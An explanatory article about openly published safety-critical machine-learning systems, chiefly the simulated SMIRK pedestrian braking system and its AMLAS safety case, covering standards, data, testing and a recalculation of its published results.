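# Open Release and Documentation of Safety-Critical Machine Learning Systems for Verification Research

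## What it means to release a safety-critical system for research

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include car brakes, aircraft collision warnings and programs that look for tumours in X-rays. Many such systems now contain a machine-learning component, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The developers of a few of these systems have published some or all of the code, trained models, data, requirements, test results and safety arguments. Outside researchers have studied this material to find out how much anyone can learn from it about whether a system is safe.

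The fullest example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator and comes with a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, observed that car safety standards describe only in broad terms what a developer must show about a learned component. Each company has to work out for itself how to collect the evidence and how much is enough. SMIRK was created because researchers who wanted to study those details had no demonstrator system with an accompanying safety case.

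### The vocabulary, with a braking car as the example

SMIRK uses a camera and a radar to brake a car automatically when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Developers of such a system start by stating its operational design domain, the conditions in which it should work, including the kind of road, the weather, the speed and the other road users. SMIRK's developers deliberately chose a small domain, in which the car drives on a rural road in clear daylight at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

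A hazard analysis then sets out how the system could hurt someone, how badly, and whether the driver could prevent it. An automatic braking system can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake hard when no pedestrian is on a collision course (ghost braking). Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as somewhat less severe, though it can kill, and barely controllable, because the driver cannot counteract an emergency stop.

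Requirements follow from the hazards and lead to two kinds of checking that outsiders often confuse. Verification checks whether the system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether the requirements and the system suit the real need and conditions of use. SMIRK's requirements, for instance, cover only pedestrians in upright poses, so a detector that finds every upright person would pass verification on that point. If a car with that detector ran over somebody who had fallen in the road, the fault would lie in the requirements, and only validation could have caught it.

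A safety case brings all of this together. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) uses the term in its common sense: a safety case argues step by step, from evidence the developers have collected, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular surroundings. An outside reader needs the argument to understand what the test logs are meant to establish, and needs the evidence because the argument would otherwise be only a set of assertions.

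A safety case is also different from a certificate. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition of certification as a third party's written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements. SMIRK's safety case went through project workshops and a journal's peer review, which is useful scrutiny but falls well short of certification.

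### Broken parts and inadequate ones

Two international standards cover different dangers from a car's electronics. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers malfunctions, such as a severed camera cable or a memory fault in the brake controller. The scope of its part on hazard analysis excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the electronics do their job when they work as built.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses hazards that can occur even when the hardware is intact and the software runs without error. For example, a detector may fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat. The standard, known as SOTIF, attributes such hazards to insufficiencies in the specification or in the performance of the system's elements. It covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

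Much of what can go wrong with a learned detector falls under SOTIF, because a network can mistake a child for a traffic cone without malfunctioning. Tambon and colleagues explain why the older standards fit such components badly. Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, and an assessor can compare the code with its specification. In machine learning, the rules are learned from the training data, so the specification must also cover the data and the learning process. Tambon and colleagues also found that SOTIF lacked strict criteria for problems such as inputs unlike the training data.

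Borg and colleagues describe the SOTIF process, in simplified form, as a loop. Developers analyse the risks that follow from their requirements and look for the conditions that could trigger each one. They verify the system against known hazardous scenarios, then use validation to search for unknown ones, which they add to the known set. If the remaining risk is small enough, they accept it; otherwise they modify the function, update the requirements and repeat the process. When a system is open, outside researchers can contribute directly to this loop by finding hazardous scenarios that were previously unknown, although this does not guarantee that anyone will modify the function.

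These documents are still being revised. SMIRK's developers worked from the preliminary version of SOTIF, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which ISO has since withdrawn. The full standard replaced it in June 2022, and by June 2026 ISO listed that edition as due for revision. A second edition, catalogued as ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, had recently been registered as a project. ISO 26262 is also under revision, and a draft third edition of its software part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, was circulating among ISO's members.

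When Tambon and colleagues wrote, no published standard dealt specifically with the certification of machine learning. ISO filled part of that gap in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles, concentrates on machine learning, and describes properties a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It does not cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO lists it as due for revision too, and work on a companion report about applying it began in June 2026, according to the entry *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* in the project register of DIN, the German standards institute. SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 cost 227 Swiss francs each, so even when a safety case is completely public, its readers have to pay to see the standards that guided it.

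### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, comes from the University of York and is free to read. It involves 34 artefacts, which are items that someone can examine, such as a dataset, a specification, a log, a model or an argument. Eleven of them are inputs, including six blank templates for arguments. The six stages produce the other 23, and each stage ends with its own argument. Developers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram in which a top claim branches into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

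In Stage 1, the developers set the scope by deciding how much the learned component must contribute to meeting the safety requirements for the whole system. They base this decision on those requirements and on descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component. The component may have to contribute less if a second sensor or a human supervisor would catch some of its errors. The stage produces the safety requirements allocated to the component.

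Stage 2 turns those into measurable requirements. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a pedestrian detector at a road crossing. At the component level, the car must identify people on or near the crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. For the model, this means that no box it draws around a person in the image may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The model must also have an accuracy of at least 0.93 and work whatever the person's pose. The stage produces both these requirements and the results of validating them, usually through expert review or simulation.

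Stage 3 concerns data and produces the most documents. The developers specify requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, justify those requirements in a report, log how they generated the data, and record whether the data meet the requirements. They produce three separate datasets: development data for training, internal test data for their own checks, and verification data.

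Stage 4 produces the trained model, a log of the choices made in developing it, and the internal test results. In Stage 5, people sufficiently independent of the developers verify the model, either by running it on the verification data or by mathematical proof, and record their results and methods in a log. The log must also document how they kept the verification data from the development team. According to Hawkins and colleagues, this separation matters in practice because a developer who sees a failing example can always find a model that handles it, but that model may still fail on every similar case.

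In Stage 6, developers integrate the model into the larger system. They produce integration test results and a log of the erroneous behaviour they expect, so that the rest of the system can tolerate it. For example, a car might judge whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result from several consecutive camera frames, which lets it tolerate a miss in one of them.

Even with all 34 artefacts public, a complete AMLAS safety case is not a safety case for a car, because AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its top-level argument explicitly assumes that the requirements handed down from the system level are correct, and the evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole system. SMIRK's safety case has the same limit. RISE, the Swedish research institute that leads the project, states in the code repository that the safety case covers only the challenges that machine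 learning adds, and that the developers assumed compliance with ISO 26262.

### What a developer can release, and what each item is good for

The 34 artefacts and the material around them fall into nine classes, each of which lets people outside the project study a question they otherwise could not.

Source code shows how the system acts on the model's output. Under the majority rule just described, a missed detection may not lead to a missed stop, and nobody can tell whether it will from the model alone. Researchers need the trained weights, the numbers that fix a network's behaviour, to check whether that particular network ever gives a wrong answer within a given range of inputs. They have done this kind of check on a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A description of the network would not have been enough, and neither would a retrained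 copy, since retraining usually produces a somewhat different network.

Training data let researchers investigate why a model fails in particular cases. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, which had impressive reported accuracy but was trained on data that came 93.6% from male patients. Someone with only the weights might have measured worse results for women but could not have traced them to the shortage of women in the training data.

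Researchers can use held-out test data to recalculate a published score and see which cases produced it. But once the images are public, later developers can tune models to them, deliberately or not, which makes the data a weaker test of those models. Publication also ends the secrecy specified in Stage 5 of AMLAS.

Researchers also need the system's requirements, hazard analysis and safety argument. Without the requirements, they can measure an error rate but cannot tell whether it violates them. Errors also differ in severity. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is far worse than reading it as 30, although both count as one misclassification. Researchers need the hazard analysis to judge whether the requirements address the right dangers. For example, a reader could not tell from SMIRK's requirements alone that its developers considered ghost braking almost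 impossible for a driver to control. The safety argument lets researchers check whether the evidence supports the conclusion and, if it doesn't, which step fails.

Researchers need the test environment to run new tests, such as checking whether the car would still stop if the pedestrian walked faster or if the simulator were different. The choice of simulator could affect the result. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a robot's mapping software can behave very differently in a simulator and on a physical machine, partly because simulators handle sensor noise such as lidar reflections poorly.

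The last class is operating records, which show whether the assumptions hold in use. If a car may rely on its detector only in daylight and hands control back to the driver when the light fades, its logs would record how often that happens and how well the driver takes over. SMIRK can never have such records from the road because RISE forbids its use in real vehicles under any circumstances.

### Open source, open weights and open documentation

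People call a system open for at least three reasons. Open source means that the licence lets anyone use, change and share the code. Open weights means that anyone can download the trained parameters, whether or not the training data is also public. Open documentation, a less settled term, means that the requirements, hazard analysis, test records and safety argument are public. A project can have any one of these without the other two.

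The table compares SMIRK and the ACAS Xu research networks with the driver-assistance program openpilot and the automated-driving platforms Baidu Apollo and Autoware. A dash means that no claim is made either way.

| System | Source code | Trained weights | Training and test data | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Public, under the GPL-3.0 licence | Public, in the code repository | Open to AI Sweden's partners, for non-commercial use | Public, for the machine-learning component |
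| ACAS Xu research networks | – | Public | – | – |
| openpilot | Public, under an open-source licence | Not available for study, according to AI Sweden | Not available for study, according to AI Sweden | None known in 2022 |
| Baidu Apollo | Public, under an open-source licence | Not available for study, according to AI Sweden | Not available for study, according to AI Sweden | None known in 2022 |
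| Autoware | Public, under an open-source licence | – | – | None known in 2022 |

Some of these entries are better supported than others. Those on the models and data of openpilot and Apollo come from *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, an undated page by AI Sweden, the Swedish AI centre that hosts SMIRK's images. The statement is part of AI Sweden's explanation of why SMIRK was needed and does not come from either project. It may well be out of date, particularly on the weights, since a program that runs a learned model on a user's own hardware has to deliver the parameters in some form. The "none known" entries are inferred from Borg and colleagues' belief that theirs was a pioneering safety case for an open-source, fully transparent learned component. These entries describe the situation in 2022 and may have been incomplete even then.

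With those reservations, the comparison suggests that open-source licensing does not by itself produce a safety case. Open-source driving software already existed when Borg and colleagues complained that researchers had no demonstrator with one. A developer can comply fully with a licence such as the GPL without writing down a requirement or analysing a hazard, because the licence governs the copying and changing of code and obliges whoever distributes a program to pass on its source.

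Documentation of that kind takes a lot of separate work. SMIRK's took a two-year project with people from six organisations, including two formal inspections of the requirements and the data specification. The work covered only one component on an almost empty simulated road, yet Borg and colleagues list the sheer size of the resulting safety case among their findings. They hope others will build on it, for example by extending the operational design domain or reusing the evidence. In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson also offer the system for research on verification and validation, requirements engineering and testing.

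Some parts of SMIRK are more open than others. Of the 34 artefacts, Borg and colleagues present 30 in the paper and put the trained model in the public repository. AI Sweden holds the remaining three, the datasets, and gives its partner organisations access under a licence that rules out commercial use. Anyone else who wants the images would have to regenerate them with the project's scripts, which requires Pro-SiVIC, the proprietary simulator in which SMIRK runs.

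## A braking system published with its safety case

SMIRK assists a human driver only by braking. It counts as Level 1 on the engineering society SAE's scale of driving automation, where a system controls either the steering or the speed and the driver does everything else. SMIRK controls a simulated Audi A4 in ESI's Pro-SiVIC simulator. Its developers assumed that a car using it would also have other assistance systems, such as one for detecting large animals.

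The operational design domain is deliberately small, to make a complete safety case feasible. The rural road is a single lane of asphalt through open green fields, the sun is overhead in a clear sky, and the sensors are clean. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h, and the one pedestrian allowed either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### One braking decision

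Suppose the car is travelling at 70 km/h and a person is standing in its lane. The radar detects and tracks an object ahead. A short program then calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, assuming both keep their present speed and direction. The system does nothing further until that time drops below 4 seconds, when the object is about 78 metres away in this case. The developers took the threshold from PeVi, an earlier pedestrian detection system whose architecture SMIRK follows, and checked it against braking distances at different car speeds.

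When the estimated time to collision is below 4 seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to its pedestrian detector, a neural network of the YOLOv5 family. YOLOv5 divides an image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts boxes around possible objects, each with a confidence score. The developers chose a small version that balanced speed and accuracy, left its design unchanged and trained it from scratch to recognise only pedestrians. The trained network has about 7.5 million parameters and takes up 14 megabytes. SMIRK accepts a box as a pedestrian if its confidence score is at least 0.448.

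SMIRK does not brake on an image if its pedestrian detector finds nobody. Otherwise, the image goes to the safety cage, whose main part is an anomaly detector. This is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. It was trained on the development images, so it should reconstruct pedestrians well and unfamiliar things badly. SMIRK rejects the input if the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004.

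Borg and colleagues found that the autoencoder's performance depended heavily on which pixels they gave it. With whole images, it showed promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or a sphere changed too little of the picture to stand out. They got the best results by cutting out the detected box and stretching its contents to the average proportions of a pedestrian.

A rule check then rejects physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the overall confidence is high enough, SMIRK signals the brakes, and the first release always brakes with full force. The image analysis has to keep up with a camera that takes 10 images a second, and the slowest analysis in the system tests took 52 milliseconds, about half the time available. At 70 km/h the car travels just under 2 metres between images, so a faster detector would shorten the stop very little.

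One design decision about SMIRK's anomaly detector makes needless braking more likely, and another makes SMIRK more likely to ignore a real person. SMIRK does not use the anomaly detector on objects closer than 10 metres, because at that range it could not reliably tell cylinders from people. If the pedestrian detector first mistakes an object for a person at 8 metres, only the rule check can prevent an emergency stop. Farther away, once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly from then on, whatever later images contain. A person whom the anomaly detector wrongly rejects therefore depends on the driver to brake, whereas the pedestrian detector can still find someone a tenth of a second after missing them. Borg and colleagues consider leaving the driver in control an acceptable response to an anomaly.

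### From two hazards to measurable limits

SMIRK's only system-level safety requirement is that it must start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This covers both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. AMLAS labels its 34 artefacts from A to HH, and SMIRK's developers used the same labels in their paper, so a reader can follow each hazard from one document to the next. The table traces four of the artefacts in this way.

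| Artefact | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| System safety requirement (A) | Brake if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Brake only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Machine-learning safety requirements (H) | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is under 4 seconds | Reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data |
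| Performance limits (also in H) | At least 93% identified within 80 m; at most 7% missed within 50 m | At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m |
| Data requirements (L), examples | Every type of pedestrian in the domain, at distances from 10 to 100 m | Other objects of types that may appear in the domain |
| Operational scenarios (EE) | 25 with a pedestrian | 13 with a geometric shape |

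The system requirement on ghost braking rules out every unnecessary emergency stop, but the machine-learning requirement covers only false alarms on input unlike the training data. A lifelike shop dummy by the road might closely resemble the training data, so the machine-learning requirement might not cover a false alarm it caused. Only the numerical limit on false positives would cover that error, and only if the test images included such an object.

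All the performance limits apply to single images or short sequences of images. A limit of 0.1% allows one false positive per thousand images, but this does not translate directly into a rate of ghost braking per hour of driving. The hourly rate would depend on how often the detector runs, which is only when the radar reports an object less than 4 seconds away. A separate limit on misses within 50 metres prevents a detector that does badly at close range from passing because it does well at long range. In 99% of five-image sequences, the detector must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. It must also place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position.

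The 80-metre range covers the standing person in the example above, whom SMIRK starts to evaluate at 78 metres, but it is slightly too short for somebody running towards the car. At the top speeds in the domain, the gap closes at 85 km/h, so the time to collision drops below 4 seconds at about 94 metres. For roughly 0.6 seconds, until the person is within 80 metres, SMIRK is already deciding whether to brake but none of the numerical limits apply.

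Many of the requirements are adapted from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues. The 93% comes from the worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated it for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Those checks can show that 93% is achievable and that the simulated car brakes in time with a detector of that quality. They do not derive the figure from a number of deaths or injuries judged tolerable, which a developer who used it in a real car would still have to do.

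The developers then wrote 20 data requirements in four groups, which cover whether the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They also published a matrix that links these to the machine-learning requirements they support. For example, one data requirement calls for images of crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and the matrix links it to the 93% limit. A reader can compare the distances in the developers' log of how they generated the images with a chart of the distances in the finished dataset.

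The data requirements also call for pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h, but the slowest pedestrian in the generation log walks at 1 metre per second (3.6 km/h). The images used to train and evaluate the detector therefore show only moving pedestrians, although SMIRK's later driving tests did include standing ones.

The project's two formal inspections were Fagan inspections. Each reviewer studied the document alone from an assigned perspective, and after two weeks everyone met to compare findings. The authors then revised the document, and the reviewers who had raised problems confirmed that the revisions solved them. To judge how much work remained, the developers used capture-recapture, a technique ecologists use to estimate animal populations. The less the reviewers' lists of problems overlap, the more problems probably remain. The inspection of the requirements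 led to two new requirements, under which the detector must work whatever the pedestrian's size and appearance. All the reviewers worked in automotive research and development, but they came from the organisations that wrote the paper.

### Eight people and five shapes

Scripts running in the Pro-SiVIC simulator generated SMIRK's images, along with labels and other data, about 185 gigabytes in all. The eight human figures, taken from the simulator's catalogue, are a child, a male construction worker, and a woman and a man in each of three styles of clothing. Each figure appears in 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from the left or the right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it moves along the road, towards or away from the camera. The car stands still throughout, and the camera records 10 images a second.

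The developers used a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder as non-pedestrian objects. Each shape has only 20 scenarios, all with it crossing the road at a right angle and a fixed speed. AI Sweden's *SMIRK Dataset* page describes all five as grey.

With so few figures, a random split of the images would have put the same figure in both the training and test data, so the developers kept all images of each figure in the same dataset.

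| Dataset | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business casual woman, business man | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Business woman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This makes the verification data a fair test of whether the detector can recognise somebody new. For example, it had never trained on a child but had to find one in verification. But the data is less varied than its size implies, because the 208,884 verification images show only three people, at roughly 69,000 images each, and two shapes. Testing the detector on another thousand images of the same construction worker in the same field would add little new information.

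The developers also compared the pedestrian figures with Swedish accident statistics. Adult men make up 57% of pedestrians killed in collisions with vehicles in Sweden, adult women 31%, and people under 20 12%. SMIRK's eight figures are 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. Borg and colleagues raised the share of women to reduce the risk of gender bias. They could not go further because the simulator's catalogue had no girls or female road workers.

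### Why a "false positive" may be a real pedestrian

The testers score a detector by comparing the box it draws with the correct box, which the simulator supplies. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. SMIRK's developers set the pass mark at 0.5.

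A predicted box that scores at least 0.5 is a true positive, and one that scores less is a false positive. A false negative is an image that contains a pedestrian but no predicted box. True negatives have no useful meaning here, since any patch of grass without a box around it would count as one. The usual false positive rate depends on a count of true negatives, so SMIRK's requirement uses false positives per image instead.

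Under these definitions, a false positive can arise in two ways. The detector may draw a box around something that isn't a pedestrian, such as a cone, or it may find a real pedestrian but draw the box badly. Borg and colleagues show an example of the second kind with an IoU of 0.3, in which the predicted box is much smaller than the correct one. The correct box was itself doubtful, because a single pixel of the pedestrian below the visible arm had probably made it far larger. In another example, the predicted box is much too big and the IoU is 0.4. If either pedestrian had been on a collision course, braking would have been right.

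A small error in a box's position is more likely to produce a false positive when the pedestrian is far away. Suppose a distant child fills a box 4 pixels wide and 10 high, and the detector draws a box of the right size 2 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 20 pixels and together cover 60, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.33 and the detection counts as a false positive. The same 2-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.95 for a nearby adult who fills a box 80 pixels wide and 200 high.

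The pass mark of 0.5 also accepts a box that contains the whole pedestrian but has twice the correct area. SMIRK's developers kept the AMLAS example's 10% limit on oversized boxes, but applied it to the labels in the data, not to the model's own boxes. This leniency may be reasonable for a braking system, because SMIRK has to detect that a person is there but doesn't need a perfect outline.

Borg and colleagues also chose a simpler formula for selecting the model, because readers of a safety case can understand it more easily. By default, YOLOv5 saves the version from training that scores best on a formula that mostly rewards tightly fitting boxes. They replaced this formula with average precision at an IoU of 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, and average precision summarises the two across all possible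 confidence thresholds.

The confidence threshold of 0.448 is a compromise between the two hazards. With a higher threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people. The developers set the threshold at a level that met the limit on false positives in part of the development data.

Borg and colleagues say that their team took considerable time to agree on terminology, and that newcomers were baffled that a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. They now use "false positive" only for the detector's boxes and "ghost braking" for what the car does. Readers of the published results also need to distinguish the two, because a count of false positives is weak evidence of unnecessary braking until someone has checked what was in the images.

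### Tests of the detector and of the car

The company Semcon led the model's development with support from RISE. Engineers from another company, Infotiv, led the verification and took no part in development. This meets the AMLAS condition of separate teams, although both belonged to the same research project and shared an interest in its success.

The verification team measured the detector on the whole verification set and on eight parts of it, including near and far pedestrians, walkers and runners, and men, women and children. The set contains only one man, one woman and one child. The man is a construction worker and the woman is a business woman, so any difference between the results for men and women could come from their clothing. The group for partly hidden pedestrians contains only people at the edge of the camera's view, because SMIRK's road has nothing for a person to stand behind.

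The driving tests ran the whole system with the car moving. For pedestrians, the developers varied the starting side, distance, figure, walking speed, direction and car speed, which gives 2,430 possible combinations; for shapes, there are 324. They used pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values in at least one scenario, to reduce these to 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. They then repeated all 38 after randomly changing every numerical value by up to 10% in either direction. Three further tests used measurements from these runs to check that SMIRK recognised the pedestrians, ignored the shapes and processed at least 10 images a second.

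The 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair of figure and direction, although Borg and colleagues describe the pairwise coverage as complete. Six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers at most one. In the published list, only two of the six figures face directly away from the car, and one of those stands still. The developers may have dropped combinations that could never end in a collision, but that would not explain why the other four never face away, because any of the figures could walk down the middle of the road.

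The developers listed "stationary" and "on the road" among the values to test for the shapes, but every shape in the published list starts beside the road and moves across it. The list therefore leaves out a cone standing still in the car's lane, which is probably the most ordinary object that could provoke ghost braking.

The business man from the development data also appears in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios in the driving tests, so those four do not test whether SMIRK can recognise somebody new. None of the 13 shape scenarios uses the cylinder from the development data.

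A pedestrian scenario passes if SMIRK starts emergency braking, even if the car still hits the person, so two scenarios that ended in a collision did not count as failures. The system requirement only requires SMIRK to brake, and allows for a late stop that merely softens the impact. Someone who reads that every test passed could assume that the car never hit anybody.

### The argument and the verdict

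The safety argument uses these documents to support its top claim, that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements within the operational design domain. One branch covers how the developers built the component, and the other covers its use in the car.

The claim about missed pedestrians is divided into claims about performance and robustness, both supported by the verification results. For ghost braking, the requirements part of the argument is based on the safety cage. The evidence that the cage works comes from the later stages, mainly the tests with geometric shapes. Inspections and automatic checks of the dataset support a further claim that the data are good enough.

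The argument also includes the claim that the test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate. For most developers, this would be among the hardest claims to support, because they test in a simulator but their systems will run in real cars. SMIRK's developers could support it easily because SMIRK operates only in the Pro-SiVIC simulator, where they tested it.

The verification team concluded that the component met all its requirements. The pedestrian detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, so this conclusion applies only to its combination with the anomaly detector. Borg and colleagues conclude that they have provided sufficient evidence that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe in its operational design domain. AI Sweden goes further and describes the argument and its 34 artefacts as "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals. Borg and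 colleagues' wording is better, because a safety case built on tests can support a conclusion about the conditions tested but cannot prove that no failure remains.

### Limits that the developers state

Borg and colleagues did not systematically analyse how the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle. They believe the requirements would carry over, and expect the parts on data and deployment to change most. They also warn that SMIRK is a single system, whereas a modern car combines many, and that a production version would need a language better suited to safety-critical software than Python.

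The most serious limit of the simulated data concerns negative examples, the images used to teach a detector what is not a pedestrian. A camera on a real road records fence posts, animals, shadows and litter without anyone planning it. In SMIRK's simulated world, nothing appears unless a script puts it there, and almost nothing varies except the clouds. Empty scenes and scenes with a cylinder make up just under 2% of the development images. The developers found the cylinders essential because without them the detector could not learn to tell people from simple shapes. They regard how to specify negative examples for simulated data as an open question.

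This limit matters most for ghost braking, which the developers rated as almost impossible for a driver to control. They gave an animal and a traffic cone as examples of possible causes, but SMIRK's evidence includes only a plain grey cone and no animal. The evidence on ghost braking comes from five shapes in a hundred scenarios and 13 drives, plus the repeats, compared with eight human figures in thousands of scenarios for missed pedestrians. An outsider who wanted to strengthen the safety case could usefully start with the evidence on ghost braking.

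The simulated radar is simplified too. Every pedestrian returns the same echo, and every shape, whether a cube or a pyramid, returns the echo of a sphere. The developers say that more elaborate echoes might have changed the system test results, and that judging how realistic the echoes are would take a sensor expert.

The safety case does not address deliberate attacks. SOTIF excludes them, so the developers gave security a low priority and did not test, for instance, whether a printed pattern on a coat could hide its wearer from the detector. They plan to use SMIRK to study such attacks. They also keep a log of known weaknesses, which covers partly visible pedestrians, distant children and the anomaly detector's poor performance at close range.

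### What a researcher can still obtain

The public repository from Socha and colleagues at RISE holds the code, the trained detector and the test reports, but little has happened there since publication. Its citation file lists version 0.99, dated 30 June 2022. In June 2026, a software catalogue's entry for the repository, based on data about ten months old, listed no formal releases, four forks (copies that other users make to work on) and no open issues. The last recorded change was more than two years old. The lack of open issues might mean that the software works well or that hardly anyone is using it.

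Running the code now takes some effort because it needs Python 3.7, which the Python project stopped supporting in 2023, and TensorFlow 2.3, a 2020 version of the machine-learning library. A file in the repository records the code's 110 package dependencies, which should help someone rebuild the original set-up if the old packages can still be downloaded. In November 2025 the repository's front page still listed further instructions for reproducing the results as forthcoming in the documentation.

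In their paper on the software, Socha and colleagues wrote that all the training data were publicly available, but in April 2024 AI Sweden offered the images only to its partners. AI Sweden listed the size as 120 gigabytes, while Borg and colleagues give 185. The download consists of zip files, so compression may account for the difference, but neither source explains it. Researchers who obtain the images should check that all 13 figures and shapes are there before comparing their results with the published ones.

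The command that evaluates the pedestrian detector needs only the images, the trained weights and a confidence threshold, so a researcher with the data could repeat that part of the verification without the simulator, on an ordinary computer with the right software. Generating new images or repeating the driving tests requires Pro-SiVIC. The front page of Socha and colleagues' repository has no instructions for obtaining a licence and does not specify which version to use, and it is unclear whether a newcomer could still buy a compatible version. Borg and colleagues encourage others to adapt SMIRK to different simulators, which would remove the dependence on a single vendor. Anyone who adapts it would need to repeat the driving tests before relying on the safety case, because similar scenarios can turn out differently in another simulator.

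## What recalculating the published results reveals

Borg and colleagues printed the counts behind nearly all their percentages, including how many pedestrians SMIRK found and missed at different distances. Anyone can therefore check, without the images or the simulator, whether the results support the verdict that the learned component met all its requirements. They do for most of the requirements, but the component breaks one limit as the developers wrote it, and its miss rate for one type of pedestrian is much higher than its average.

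The counts below come from the paper. The sums and rates calculated from them are new unless credited to the paper, and SMIRK's developers have not reviewed them. The developers may be able to explain some of the discrepancies, but the front page of Socha and colleagues' repository listed no corrections in November 2025.

### A 1% limit tested as 3%

SMIRK's limit on repeated misses allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain two or more misses of a pedestrian within 80 metres. However, the developers compared their reported results with a limit of 3%.

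| Verification data, within 80 m | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences with two or more misses | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% (201 of 152,395) | 2.3% (3,499 of 152,090) |
| False positives per image | 0.1% | 0.21% (330 of 158,066) | 0.015% (23 of 158,066) |

With the anomaly detector, 3,499 sequences contain two or more misses, but the written limit allows only about 1,520. Without the detector, the component easily meets the limit on repeated misses but produces twice the permitted number of false positives. Neither version meets both limits as written, so the conclusion that SMIRK met every requirement depends on the 3%.

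Either the 1% limit or the 3% limit could be the mistake. The 3% appears in the results for both the internal test data and the verification data, so it is not a single misprint. The developers probably didn't choose it to make a failing result pass either, since the internal test result of 0.24% would have met the 1% limit. The paper's sections on requirements and results don't explain the discrepancy, which remained after the journal's peer review. Developers can have good reasons to relax a limit, but an assessor can judge those reasons only if the safety case records them.

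### The construction worker

On the verification data, the anomaly detector rejected 2,762 correct detections of real pedestrians. All of them were within 50 metres, because the anomaly detector reduces the number of correct detections by 2,762 both across all distances and within 50 metres.

Borg and colleagues also give separate results for men, women and children. The verification data represents these groups with one construction worker, one business woman and one child. Subtracting one set of results from the other shows which people the anomaly detector rejected.

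| Figure | Misses, pedestrian detector alone | Misses with the anomaly detector | Increase | Miss rate within 50 m, with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 | About 8.4% (estimate) |
| Business woman | 74 | 87 | 13 | About 0.3% (estimate) |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 | 0.8% (published) |

The first three columns of numbers cover all distances. For the miss rate within 50 metres, the paper gives a combined figure of 3.2% (2,927 misses in 92,592 images), well under the limit of 7%. It gives a separate figure only for the child (249 misses in 30,731 images), so the other 2,678 misses must belong to the two adults. Across all distances, the woman had only 87 misses and the construction worker had 2,600, so between 2,591 and 2,600 of the misses within 50 metres must be his.

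The paper does not give the number of his images within 50 metres, but he appears in the same 616 scenarios as the child, so the number should be close to the child's 30,731. That puts his miss rate at about 8.4%. In some of these images, the pedestrian has not yet entered the camera's view or has already left it. Excluding those images would raise his miss rate to about 9%.

This does not breach the 7% limit, which applies to all pedestrians together. SMIRK has no numerical limit for each type of pedestrian, but it requires the component to identify people whatever their appearance. Within 50 metres, the component misses the construction worker about thirty times as often as the business woman. Whether that violates the requirement is a matter of opinion, because the requirement doesn't define how large a difference is acceptable.

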